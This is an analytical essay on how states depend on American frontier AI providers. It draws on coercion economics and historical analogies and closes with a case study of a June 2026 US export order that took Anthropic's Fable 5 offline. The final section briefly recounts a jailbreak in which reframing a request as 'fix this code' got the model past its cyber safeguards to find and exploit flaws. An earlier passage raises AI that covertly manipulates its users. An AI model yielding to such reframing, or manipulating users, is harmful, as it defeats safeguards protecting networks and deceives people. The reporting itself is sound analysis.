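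Open weights limit a supplier's power most directly, because nobody can take back a published model. How well they substitute for closed models depends on the task. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the leading American closed models on cyberattacks, with the closed models' safeguards off. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the closed models 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. A ministry that summarises documents would notice much less of a difference than one that defends networks. A ministry that relied on Kimi K3 would still depend on Moonshot to keep publishing new models.

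### From hubs to chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known account of how concentrated supply becomes political power in a 2019 article on "weaponised interdependence". They observe that global networks such as payments and the internet tend to grow around a few hubs. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and institutions capable of using that authority. It can then learn what others are doing from what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

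Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Frontier AI meets both conditions. The developers are under American jurisdiction, and the United States has a working export-control office and laws that let it demand data. Refusing service corresponds to the chokepoint effect, and reading data corresponds to the panopticon effect. Shaping answers has no clear counterpart, since SWIFT delivers a bank's message without rewriting it, while an AI assistant composes the text that the official reads.

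### The cost of a cut-off

Farrell and Newman explain where power comes from but don't measure it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) propose a measure in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their theory, a dominant state, the hegemon, threatens to cut foreign firms off from what it controls unless they comply with a demand. A firm complies only if complying costs less than losing access, so the hegemon's power is the gap between what the firm earns with access and what it could earn without it.

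A standard model can put a number on this gap. Suppose a country buys an input, such as AI services, from several suppliers. Supplier i charges the price pᵢ, and aᵢ reflects how useful its product is. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily buyers switch: if one supplier becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, purchases from it fall by about s% relative to the other. The model keeps s constant and assumes it is greater than 1. The price index for the input is then

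P = (Σ aᵢ pᵢ^(1−s))^(1/(1−s))

and supplier i's share of spending is aᵢ pᵢ^(1−s) / P^(1−s). If the country loses suppliers with a combined share w, only the fraction 1 − w of the sum remains. The new price index is

P′ = ((1 − w) P^(1−s))^(1/(1−s)) = P (1 − w)^(−1/(s−1))

With s = 3, losing half the supply raises the index by 41%. Losing 90% multiplies it by 3.2, and losing 99% multiplies it by 10.

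Suppose the input accounts for 5% of total costs and stays at 5% because buyers use less of it as its price rises. Total costs are then multiplied by (P′/P)^0.05. The results below are illustrative, since neither the 5% nor the values of s are estimates for AI.

| Share of supply lost (w) | Rise in total costs, s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 12.2% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
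| 99% | 25.9% | 12.2% | 5.9% |

A small alternative supplier can protect a country far more than its market share suggests, because the damage rises most steeply as the lost share nears 100%. With s = 3, cutting the lost share from 99% to 90% halves the damage, while cutting it from 60% to 50% saves only about 0.6% of total costs.

The price index formula matches the one in Clayton and colleagues, except that their w is a share of foreign purchases only, because they treat domestic alternatives separately. Suppose half of the country's AI spending goes to domestic suppliers, and buyers switch less easily between foreign and domestic products than among foreign ones (an elasticity of 1.5 instead of 3, the same ratio as in the paper). Losing 99% of the foreign supply then raises total costs by 4.3% instead of 12.2%.

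Their final measure is lost profit. With the returns to scale they assume, the fall in profits is about four times the rise in costs when both are measured in logarithms, so a 5.9% rise in costs would cut profits by about a fifth.

Clayton and colleagues apply the full model to 2019 trade data and find that American power relies heavily on financial services and Chinese power almost entirely on manufactured goods. Finance is a small part of most countries' spending, but the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90% of the foreign supply, and the alternatives are poor. AI could come to resemble finance in these respects, although the estimates predate ChatGPT and don't treat AI as a separate sector.

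The most uncertain number for AI is s. ChatGPT and Claude are close substitutes, but a cut-off by the American government would remove both, so s depends on how well a Chinese or European model can replace them. It also depends on whether a single company or a whole economy is switching. Calvó López and Golub, in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains*, argue that whole economies are far more adaptable than individual companies because they have more possible substitutes. The model assumes firms have fully adjusted to the loss, so it describes the months or years after a cut-off and understates the damage in the first week. It also leaves out the harm to particular institutions, such as a tax office that can't process returns.

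The calculation also assumes that buyers can reduce their use of AI, which lowers the estimated rise in costs. If they couldn't, total costs with s = 3 would rise by 11% instead of 5.9% when they lose 90% of supply, and by 45% instead of 12.2% when they lose 99%. In 2026 most organisations could still go back to working without AI, but this gets harder as they lose the staff and routines that AI replaced.

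### Why threats drive customers away

A hegemon has reason to make its customers more dependent. It can sell cheaply so that foreign alternatives never grow, or demand that customers use those alternatives less. But Clayton and colleagues show that customers who anticipate this can respond in ways that destroy the hegemon's power and leave everyone poorer.

Suppose ten countries can use an American AI service that improves as more of them join. If n countries use it, it is worth 60 + 4n to each, or 100 when all ten do. A country that relies on its own alternative instead gets 70. If it joins the American service, it neglects that alternative and would get only 50 from it after a cut-off.

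The United States can therefore demand up to 50 from each member, leaving the member with 50. A government that expects this will stay out and keep its 70. If all ten reason this way, each gets 70 instead of 100, and the United States gets nothing.

Suppose instead that the United States credibly promises to take no more than 10%. All ten countries join and keep 90 each, while the United States collects 100 in total. In the theory, a hegemon can thus gain from rules that bind only itself, and Clayton and colleagues interpret some international organisations this way. Making the promise credible is hard. The United States reversed its own rules on AI chips within months in 2025, and foreign governments will remember that when it makes further promises.

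Countries can also hurt each other by leaving. If six of the ten leave despite the promise, the service is worth only 76 to the remaining four. After paying 10% they keep 68.4, which is less than 70, so they leave too. Each of the six ignored its effect on the rest. States could avoid this by coordinating, for example by sharing one alternative instead of building six.

The complete break-up is an extreme result of the simplest version of the theory. In the general version, countries only shift towards self-reliance, and judging by the table above, they need to shift only a little. Getting 10% of supply from elsewhere gives up little of the gain from a shared service and removes much of the threat.

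AI also fits the theory less well than payments do, because a chatbot can summarise a document for its only user, while a payment system is useless if nobody else is on it. AI services get better with more customers, mainly because customers pay for research and training, but the effect is weaker than in payments. One country's departure would therefore do less harm to the others than in the example.

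Some signs suggest that threats deter customers. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relations with AI companies, foreign partners will come to mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. The share of sovereign AI projects with no disclosed foreign partner has also risen recently, over a period that includes the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But governments usually plan such projects well in advance, so the withdrawal probably explains little of the rise.

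### Whether firms or their government hold the power

The theories so far treat the hegemon as a single actor that controls both the American government and American AI. Clayton and colleagues assume that the hegemon's companies have no choice about carrying out its threats. Others see the companies as powers in their own right. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer's view that technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, and expects they could cut off weaker states in disputes over taxes or content moderation. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, add that a company can deter regulation by threatening to move elsewhere. Their example is Singapore, where technology made up 17.7% of the economy in 2024.

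When the American government and a company have disagreed, the government has usually had the stronger legal tools. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Earlier, after a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. But the government also needed Anthropic's technology. Segal notes that the American military was using Claude in its operations in Iran at the time.

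Common Wealth calls states and companies "frenemies" that govern together and sometimes weaken each other. Singh and Reuel sort dealings between them into four types, according to whether the state or the company acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other. Both descriptions are more realistic than treating the relationship as a simple contest, but neither predicts who will win a given dispute.

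Whether the company or the US government holds power over a dependent state varies by channel. Either can refuse service, so a foreign ministry needs both to be willing. The company holds the data, and the government can compel it to hand some over. The company has most of the influence over the model's answers because it chooses the training data and instructions every day, while the government would have to press for changes and might leave evidence of doing so. A quarrel between the two does little to protect a dependent state, since either can interrupt the supply.

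If the United States wants ASML to stop selling machines to China, it can pressure the company or the Dutch government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) works out when a hegemon does better to pressure firms and when to pressure governments. Private firms are easier to push because each considers only its own costs. If one firm gives up a Chinese technology under pressure, the technology becomes slightly less useful to the others, so they give it up more easily. A government would take this effect into account and resist harder.

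A government, however, can be pressured to accept a loss in one sector to avoid a larger loss in another. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country's banks 30 and its telephone companies 5, and the United States wants the telephone companies to drop a Chinese supplier, which would cost them 12. Threatening only the telephone companies fails because they would lose more by complying, but threatening the government can succeed because the cut-off would cost the country 35 in total. A state that uses American AI throughout its economy could therefore face demands about matters other than AI, such as a digital tax.

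The same reasoning applies to the EU, although the paper doesn't discuss it. A member state deciding whether to give in to an American demand considers the effect on itself but not on the other 26, much as a firm ignores the effect on its competitors. If Sweden drops a European AI supplier, that supplier has less money to improve its product for France. If the member states bargained as a union, they would take these effects into account, but each decision would also cover more sectors and countries, so the United States could threaten more of them at once.

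## Comparisons with monopoly, Dune's CHOAM and earlier controlled technologies

Writers often compare American AI companies to older enterprises such as railway monopolies, oil cartels or the East India Company, and a few compare them to CHOAM, a company in Frank Herbert's 1965 novel *Dune*. A comparison can suggest a mechanism to look for or a solution that has worked before. It can't prove that AI will follow the same course, because the writer chose the example for its similarities to AI, and its outcome may have depended on a difference. It helps to ask the same questions about every example: who owned the supplier, who decided on access, what substitutes existed, what customers could do, and how the arrangement changed or ended.

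### Monopoly

The law defines monopoly more strictly than everyday speech, which uses the word for any supplier too big to avoid. In 1956 the US Supreme Court defined monopoly power as "the power to control prices or exclude competition", and European courts ask whether a company can act largely independently of its competitors and customers.

No frontier developer comes close to meeting that test on its own. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gives the two companies' models the same score and values each at about $1.2 trillion. If either company doubled its prices, many customers would move to the other, or to Google.

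Some scholars expect this competition to fade because they see AI as a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject this view, but they give the exact condition for it, which is that one firm can supply any quantity more cheaply than two firms that split it:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Their example is a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be wasteful. Competition between the two would also push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, so neither owner would recover the cost of building their factory.

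Two companies that each train a frontier model also spend more than one would, so AI fits the formula at any given moment. Goldstein and Salib dispute that the expense keeps rivals out, arguing that a follower can train an equally good model six months later for a fraction of the cost. They also think user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on tasks with checkable answers. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* reports the opposite view, that without antitrust rules and other regulation, concentration in generative AI could cause systemic risks and stark inequality. That view relies on an estimate that the training cost of the most advanced models doubles every six months, faster than the growth Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

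Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument on prices. But the followers they name are Meta, which is American, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which are Chinese, so a Swedish ministry would still have to choose between the United States and China as its supplier.

Competition law can treat companies that answer to one government as a single group. The European Commission did this with China's state energy companies in 2016, when one of them joined a French-led nuclear project in Britain, because Beijing could coordinate their business decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't meet that standard, since they compete fiercely and Washington doesn't set their prices. They act as one supplier only when the government orders both to refuse a customer.

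*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, draws this distinction for mineral refining, where the near-monopolist that matters is a country and it uses its power through an export licence instead of a price. The difference affects the remedy. Suppose a country buys 100 − P units of AI at price P, each unit costs 20 to supply, and there is no substitute. A monopolist maximises (P − 20)(100 − P), so it charges 60 and sells 40 units. The buyers' gain, which is the value of the service to them minus what they pay, is 40²/2 = 800. If a court splits the monopolist into competing firms, the price falls to 20, sales rise to 80 and the gain becomes 80²/2 = 3,200.

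An export ban reduces foreign customers' gain to zero under either monopoly or competition. Breaking up an American monopolist would make them better off, but they would then lose four times as much if Washington cut them off.

### CHOAM and the votes in AI companies

*Dune* takes place in an interstellar empire that has banned computers. CHOAM, short for Combine Honnete Ober Advancer Mercantiles, runs nearly all trade between its planets. The most valuable product by far is melange, or "the spice", a drug found on only one planet, Arrakis. The Emperor and the noble Houses control the company. Its silent partners are the Spacing Guild, which runs all transport between the stars, and the Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood that advises the nobles.

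A House takes its share of the profits through directorships. When Baron Harkonnen tells his nephew what they stand to gain from destroying a rival House, he begins with "an irrevocable directorship in the CHOAM Company". Herbert writes that the directorships were "the real evidence of political power in the Imperium". They change hands as votes shift in the Landsraad, the nobles' assembly. So a House gets its directorship partly because it is already powerful, and the income helps it stay powerful.

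If frontier AI worked like CHOAM, Sweden and Abu Dhabi would hold seats on the boards of the American companies, and a state's seats would show everyone its rank. Some foreign states do own minority stakes, but these give them little say. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign fund and Singapore's GIC have invested in Anthropic.

Anthropic's filing to go public, on 26 October 2026, shows how little control a state would gain by buying its shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has five classes of common stock and only one is for sale. Public shares carry one vote each. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six others hold 50.1% of the voting power through a single share held by a company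 called Founder LLC. A state fund with a tenth of the remaining votes would have about 5% of the total, and all the outside shareholders together could not outvote the seven.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangement shortly before the company filed its S-1, when the trust chose four of seven directors, one seat was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. The trustees choose their own successors under an agreement that isn't public. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Neither the founders nor the trust represents any government.

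Amodei has said that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in companies like his, and that it happened "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

A fund in Abu Dhabi thus gets the income of a CHOAM directorship without the political influence. Its shares don't secure access either, because the American order of June 2026 applied to all foreigners, including shareholders. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) traces the closeness between Washington and the technology companies to around 2010, when the United States set up Cyber Command and designated digital infrastructure a "national strategic asset". Even if Anthropic's founders gave up their special share, the US government could block a foreign takeover on national security grounds.

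The comparison between CHOAM and AI is informal and has no established author. Neural Foundry's unsigned newsletter post *Megacorp, Defined* applies it to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and argues that Alphabet is becoming infrastructure the rest of the economy can't avoid. The post leaves out CHOAM's directorships, the political half of Herbert's idea, and ends with the question of who governs "the routes", a role the Spacing Guild holds in *Dune*.

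### OPEC and the oil weapon

Frank Herbert wrote "CHOAM is OPEC" in *Dune Genesis*, a 1980 essay in *Omni*, but didn't elaborate. The remark ends a short list of parallels between the novel and events of the time. The sentence before it compares the scarcity of oil to the scarcity of water on Arrakis, not to the spice.

Five oil-producing countries founded OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, in 1960. It is an association of governments that try to agree on how much oil to pump, and it has no shareholders and sells no oil itself. As in CHOAM, rulers bargain over shares of the income from one commodity. But the Houses in *Dune* are customers as well as owners, whereas countries that only buy oil have no seat in OPEC. In this respect AI is closer to OPEC than to CHOAM, although an AI cartel would need the United States and China to limit supply together, and at present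 they compete.

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. Prices roughly quadrupled within months. The embargo worked poorly against the targeted countries because traders rerouted oil from elsewhere, but the cut in total output hurt every importer. By contrast, a developer of hosted AI can close one government's account without affecting anyone else, and a friendly third country can't easily pass on the service because every request still goes through the developer's systems.

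Oil importers responded by founding the International Energy Agency in 1974, whose members must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. They also drilled in Alaska and the North Sea and used less oil. OPEC's share of world production fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third by 1985. The nearest equivalent to a stockpile for hosted AI is a downloaded open-weight model and the chips to run it, which a government can keep in reserve even if it prefers Claude for daily use.

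IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* likens compute to oil because a few countries have most of it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) looks for lessons in how states took control of their oil industries from foreign companies. Saudi Arabia, for example, had bought out the American owners of its national oil company by 1980. It could do so because the oil was in Saudi ground and stayed there when the ownership changed. If Sweden seized a Microsoft data centre, by contrast, it would get buildings and chips but no new models. The paper also warns that cloud companies, most of them American, now market ordinary privacy and security tools as "sovereignty controls", even though the data may remain open to American access.

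### The Spacing Guild

The Guild is a much better match than CHOAM for the AI firms' power to refuse service. Anyone who wants to move goods or an army between planets, including CHOAM, has to buy passage from the Guild. It rules no planets and has few aims beyond profit, but every ruler has to stay on good terms with it.

The Guild is also vulnerable, because its navigators need the spice to find a safe path through space. At the end of the novel Paul Atreides, whose family the Harkonnens have overthrown, takes control of Arrakis and threatens to destroy the spice for good. The Guild then threatens to strand the Emperor and his troops on the planet unless he gives up the throne. Paul wins because he controls something that the Guild, as the supplier of transport, can't do without, and a CHOAM directorship plays no part in his victory.

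Paul's power over the Guild in Dune suggests that a dependent state should look for inputs that the American companies need, such as ASML's machines. But a Dutch refusal to sell the machines would take effect slowly, while Paul could stop the whole Guild at once.

The bigger mismatch is political. In *Dune*, the Guild, a private transport company, can bring down an emperor, whereas Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department. The Guild would be a closer match for AI firms if it had to take orders from one of the Houses.

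The Bene Gesserit are a closer comparison than CHOAM or the Guild for the power to shape AI's answers. *The Voice* (2024), a paper on what *Dune* can teach designers of conversational AI, makes this comparison. The Great Houses believed the sisterhood was advising them while it was manipulating them, and the paper suggests that people might never notice if AI did the same. The novel is not evidence that AI companies do this.

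### The East India Company

William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the East India Company, compared it with today's technology companies in a New York Times essay of August 2026, which the Indian newspaper DT Next also carried. In 2013 he still thought the Company had no modern equivalent, and he told TIME that he had written this in his proposal for one of the books.

The East India Company began in 1600 as a private business with a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. By 1803 it had conquered much of India and had an army of about 200,000, twice the size of Britain's. It collected taxes, minted coins and ran courts. Its London headquarters had as few as 35 staff for much of the 18th century.

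Many of the East India Company's owners also helped govern Britain. Dalrymple writes that about 40% of members of Parliament held its shares, and this overlap makes the company more like CHOAM than any AI company is. He also says that one in 20 members sat on its board, but this can't be right for any one moment, since one in 20 of the 558 members of the House of Commons would be about 28 people, and the company had only 24 directors.

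Adam Smith thought the combination of merchant and ruler was absurd. As *Slopaganda* (2025) recounts, he argued that a ruler's interest lies in the prosperity of the country, and he called government by an exclusive company of merchants perhaps "the worst of all governments for any country whatever". A company that sells AI to a tax office has a weaker form of this conflict, because it doesn't share the office's interest in having staff who can manage without the product.

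Indian rulers could trade with the French or the Dutch instead of the East India Company, or they could fight it. The Lowy Institute's review of Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* stresses that the Company's success was far from inevitable, and that it was in serious danger around 1780, when Hyderabad, the Marathas and Mysore formed an alliance against it. The alliance broke up. Clayton and colleagues describe the same coordination problem among countries that depend on one hegemon, although the Indian states faced an army rather than a supplier's prices.

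That difference limits the comparison. In 1765, after losing a war, the Mughal emperor signed a treaty that gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, so the arrangement only slightly resembled outsourcing. Dalrymple points out that technology companies increasingly supply armies, and that Elon Musk personally decided where Ukraine could use Starlink, his satellite internet service, but none of these companies can force a foreign government to sign a contract. Nvidia's market value is about equal to Germany's annual output, but this is not very informative either, because the market value reflects all the future profits that investors expect, while the output covers one year.

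Historians also disagree about why the East India Company turned to conquest. History News Network's *William Dalrymple's Case Study* notes that traditionalists think the decay of the Mughal Empire forced the Company to take up arms. If they are right, the main lesson for a dependent state is to keep its own institutions working, and the supplier's greed matters less.

Parliament began to regulate the East India Company in 1773, after bailing it out with £1.4 million. It took full control only in 1858, after a huge uprising in India, and the Company closed in 1874. Dalrymple concludes that states can master corporations. According to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, he thinks the tools to do so still exist but that today's governments lack the "political nerve" to use them.

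But this change mainly benefited Britain. Dalrymple himself says that the economic exploitation of India continued much as before. The British Crown had replaced a British company as India's ruler, and India became independent only in 1947. If Washington brought Anthropic and OpenAI under tight control, Americans might be safer from the companies' power, but Sweden would still depend on the same models, and on a US government with more control over them.

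Washington might not use its control to restrain the companies, either. Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773 to try to restrain the violent East India Company. Dalrymple observes that the Pentagon, by contrast, was trying to remove limits that Anthropic had set for itself when the two came into dispute.

### Intelsat

Customers of a controlled technology have sometimes become its owners. Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, began in 1964, when the United States was far ahead of every other country. Members invested money, received votes in proportion to their investment and shared the satellites. The American member, Comsat, a private company created by Congress, started with about 61% of the votes. The founding agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.6%.

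The other members had insisted that this agreement be temporary, and they negotiated a new one that took effect in 1973. It tied each member's investment to its use of the system and capped each member's vote at 40%. The United States gave up its majority voluntarily, partly because it wanted a single worldwide network and needed foreign partners at the other end of every call.

The United States also used its control over rocket launches to restrict other countries' satellites. France and West Germany built their own Symphonie satellites but had no suitable rocket. Washington agreed to launch them only if they weren't used commercially, in competition with Intelsat. The satellites went up in 1974 and 1975 under that condition, and European governments paid for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. By the 1990s, Ariane was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites.

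Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after undersea cables and rival satellite firms had greatly reduced the need for its shared system. Its history is encouraging for plans such as *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which proposes that middle powers develop frontier models together. But Intelsat's foreign members had leverage because a telephone network needs people in Sweden, for example, to answer calls made there. An AI company doesn't need other countries in that way. Foreign users of Claude can withhold only their money and, to some extent, their data centres and electricity.

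### GPS and Galileo

The US military owns and runs the GPS satellite navigation system, which anyone can use free of charge. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so that a receiver could be off by about 100 metres, while American forces got the precise signal. President Clinton then switched the distortion off, and typical errors fell to 10 or 20 metres.

GPS can't collect its users' data because the receivers don't transmit, but the distortion is a rare documented case of a government shaping the results of a service used worldwide. The distortion was public knowledge, and engineers corrected for it by placing a receiver at a precisely measured position, comparing that position with the one GPS gave, and broadcasting the correction to nearby receivers. An AI summary of a fishing submission has no such reference point. Two careful officials could summarise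 the submission differently and both be right, so an error of emphasis is harder to measure and correct.

European governments didn't want to rely on the goodwill of a foreign military for satellite navigation, so in 2002 they committed money to their own system, Galileo, despite American objections. A plan for private companies to share the cost collapsed in 2007, and taxpayers paid for nearly all of it. Galileo opened for general use in December 2016 and had cost roughly €10 billion by 2020.

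Ordinary phones use Galileo alongside GPS. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their devices kept using GPS and other systems. Each system can back up the other because the United States and the EU agreed in 2004 to make their signals compatible. A ministry could copy this on a small scale by ensuring that its software works with at least two AI models from different jurisdictions.

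The EU also became a supplier that can refuse access. British companies had helped to develop Galileo's encrypted signal for governments. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the Commission shut Britain out of the secure part of the programme. Britain considered building its own system but dropped the idea in 2020. A European AI supplier might likewise be just another foreign supplier to a state outside the EU.

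### The encryption controls of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and in practice they could usually get one only for products with keys of 40 bits or less. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations to try them one after another and broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. The same machines would have needed 2⁸⁸ times as long to search the keys of the 128-bit American version.

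Foreign customers therefore got a weaker product, often without realising it. In November 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Swedish members of parliament and about 15,000 tax agency employees were using the export version of Lotus Notes, an American email program. It had 64-bit keys, but the maker had arranged for the US National Security Agency to recover 24 of the bits. The agency had only the other 40 bits to guess, which made its work about 17 million (2²⁴) times easier than anyone else's. The Swedish state had bought the product even though the maker had publicly announced the design in 1996.

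The controls failed because determined people could get strong encryption without buying it from an American company. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. To export a later version legally, its developers printed the source code as books, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that they were losing sales for nothing, and the government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

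People often cite this episode to argue that export controls on AI will fail too. It supports that conclusion for open-weight models, since a file of a few terabytes is easy to copy. It is weak evidence about hosted models, because the customer never receives the file, and about chips, which are even harder to copy.

The episode also suggests that, short of a complete cut-off, the American government could let foreigners have only a weaker model than Americans get, as it did with encryption, and that many customers might accept it for years. The weaker product can also outlast the policy. In 2015, 15 years after the rules had changed, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

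### How long customers waited

| Supply | Owner | Who decided on access | What changed the customers' position | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil from OPEC members | Mostly producer states | Producer governments | Stocks, other oilfields, lower use | About 12 years from the 1973 embargo |
| Intelsat satellites | Members, by investment | Members, at first with an American majority | A new voting agreement | 9 years |
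| GPS | US military | US government | Galileo | 14 years from funding to service |
| American encryption software | Private companies | US licensing offices | Free and foreign software | Months for a copy, 9 years for the rules |
| East India Company rule | Private shareholders | The Company, later Parliament | The British state took over | 85 years from the first controls, with little relief for India |

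The time customers needed to get an alternative depended largely on what they had to build or renegotiate. A copied program reached Europe quickly, while a satellite system took more than a decade. States that depend on American AI could download a model within days but might need many years to establish a developer of their own.

Five famous cases are far too few to support a forecast, and they leave out customers who stayed dependent without a crisis for historians to write about. AI also changes much faster than most of these technologies did. Finding a position on a map was much the same task when Galileo opened in 2016 as it had been in 2002. If a European developer took 14 years to match the best AI model of 2026, there would probably be no demand for the result.

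## Cases in which states lost access or were threatened with losing it

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, known as Project Glasswing. Three days later, neither model was available to the public or to Anthropic's partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks, because its users defend computer networks and need to find security holes before attackers do.

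The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) that got Fable 5 to look for flaws in software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took their worries to senior officials, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). At least five other companies did the same on the evening of 11 June or the next morning, The Decoder reports.

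Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who says the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes and offered no details of the threat. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5 without warning.

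The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

### An export with no shipment

The Commerce Department normally publishes its export controls, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic instead applied to all foreigners.

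The Commerce Department based its licence requirement on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule meant to keep American technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before used these grounds to require licences worldwide.

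The law is also unclear about what Anthropic was exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that could count as the export: the model's weights, the dangerous content it might produce, and any use of the running model. When an official in Stockholm sends Claude a question, the weights stay on the server and only text crosses the border, so a control on weights wouldn't stop the official. A control on dangerous content might cover instructions for a cyberattack but is unlikely to cover a summary of a fishing submission.

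Only the third reading covers all foreign use, and it conflicts with the opinions the department published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

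No court decided the matter. Legion, an American legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The government can therefore use the same broad reading again until someone challenges it successfully.

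### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He said the export control was a last resort.

Anthropic disputes this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the researchers had essentially asked the model to "fix this code" after it refused to look for security problems.

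Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down, and it chose the reviewer. But the government published no evidence of its own. If the result for Kimi K2.7 is correct, the order did not deny China anything described in Amazon's report. The best argument for the order is that a safeguard with one flaw may have others, and a worse jailbreak could have exposed everything Mythos 5 can do.

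Some people suspected that the government issued the order because of a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests a broader concern about cyberattacks. The motive matters to other countries because a feud with one company might end, while concern about cyberattacks will return with each stronger model.

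### Who lost what

Anthropic said the order recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few institutions can have come to depend on it. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. His statement doesn't establish that any patient or research project was harmed.

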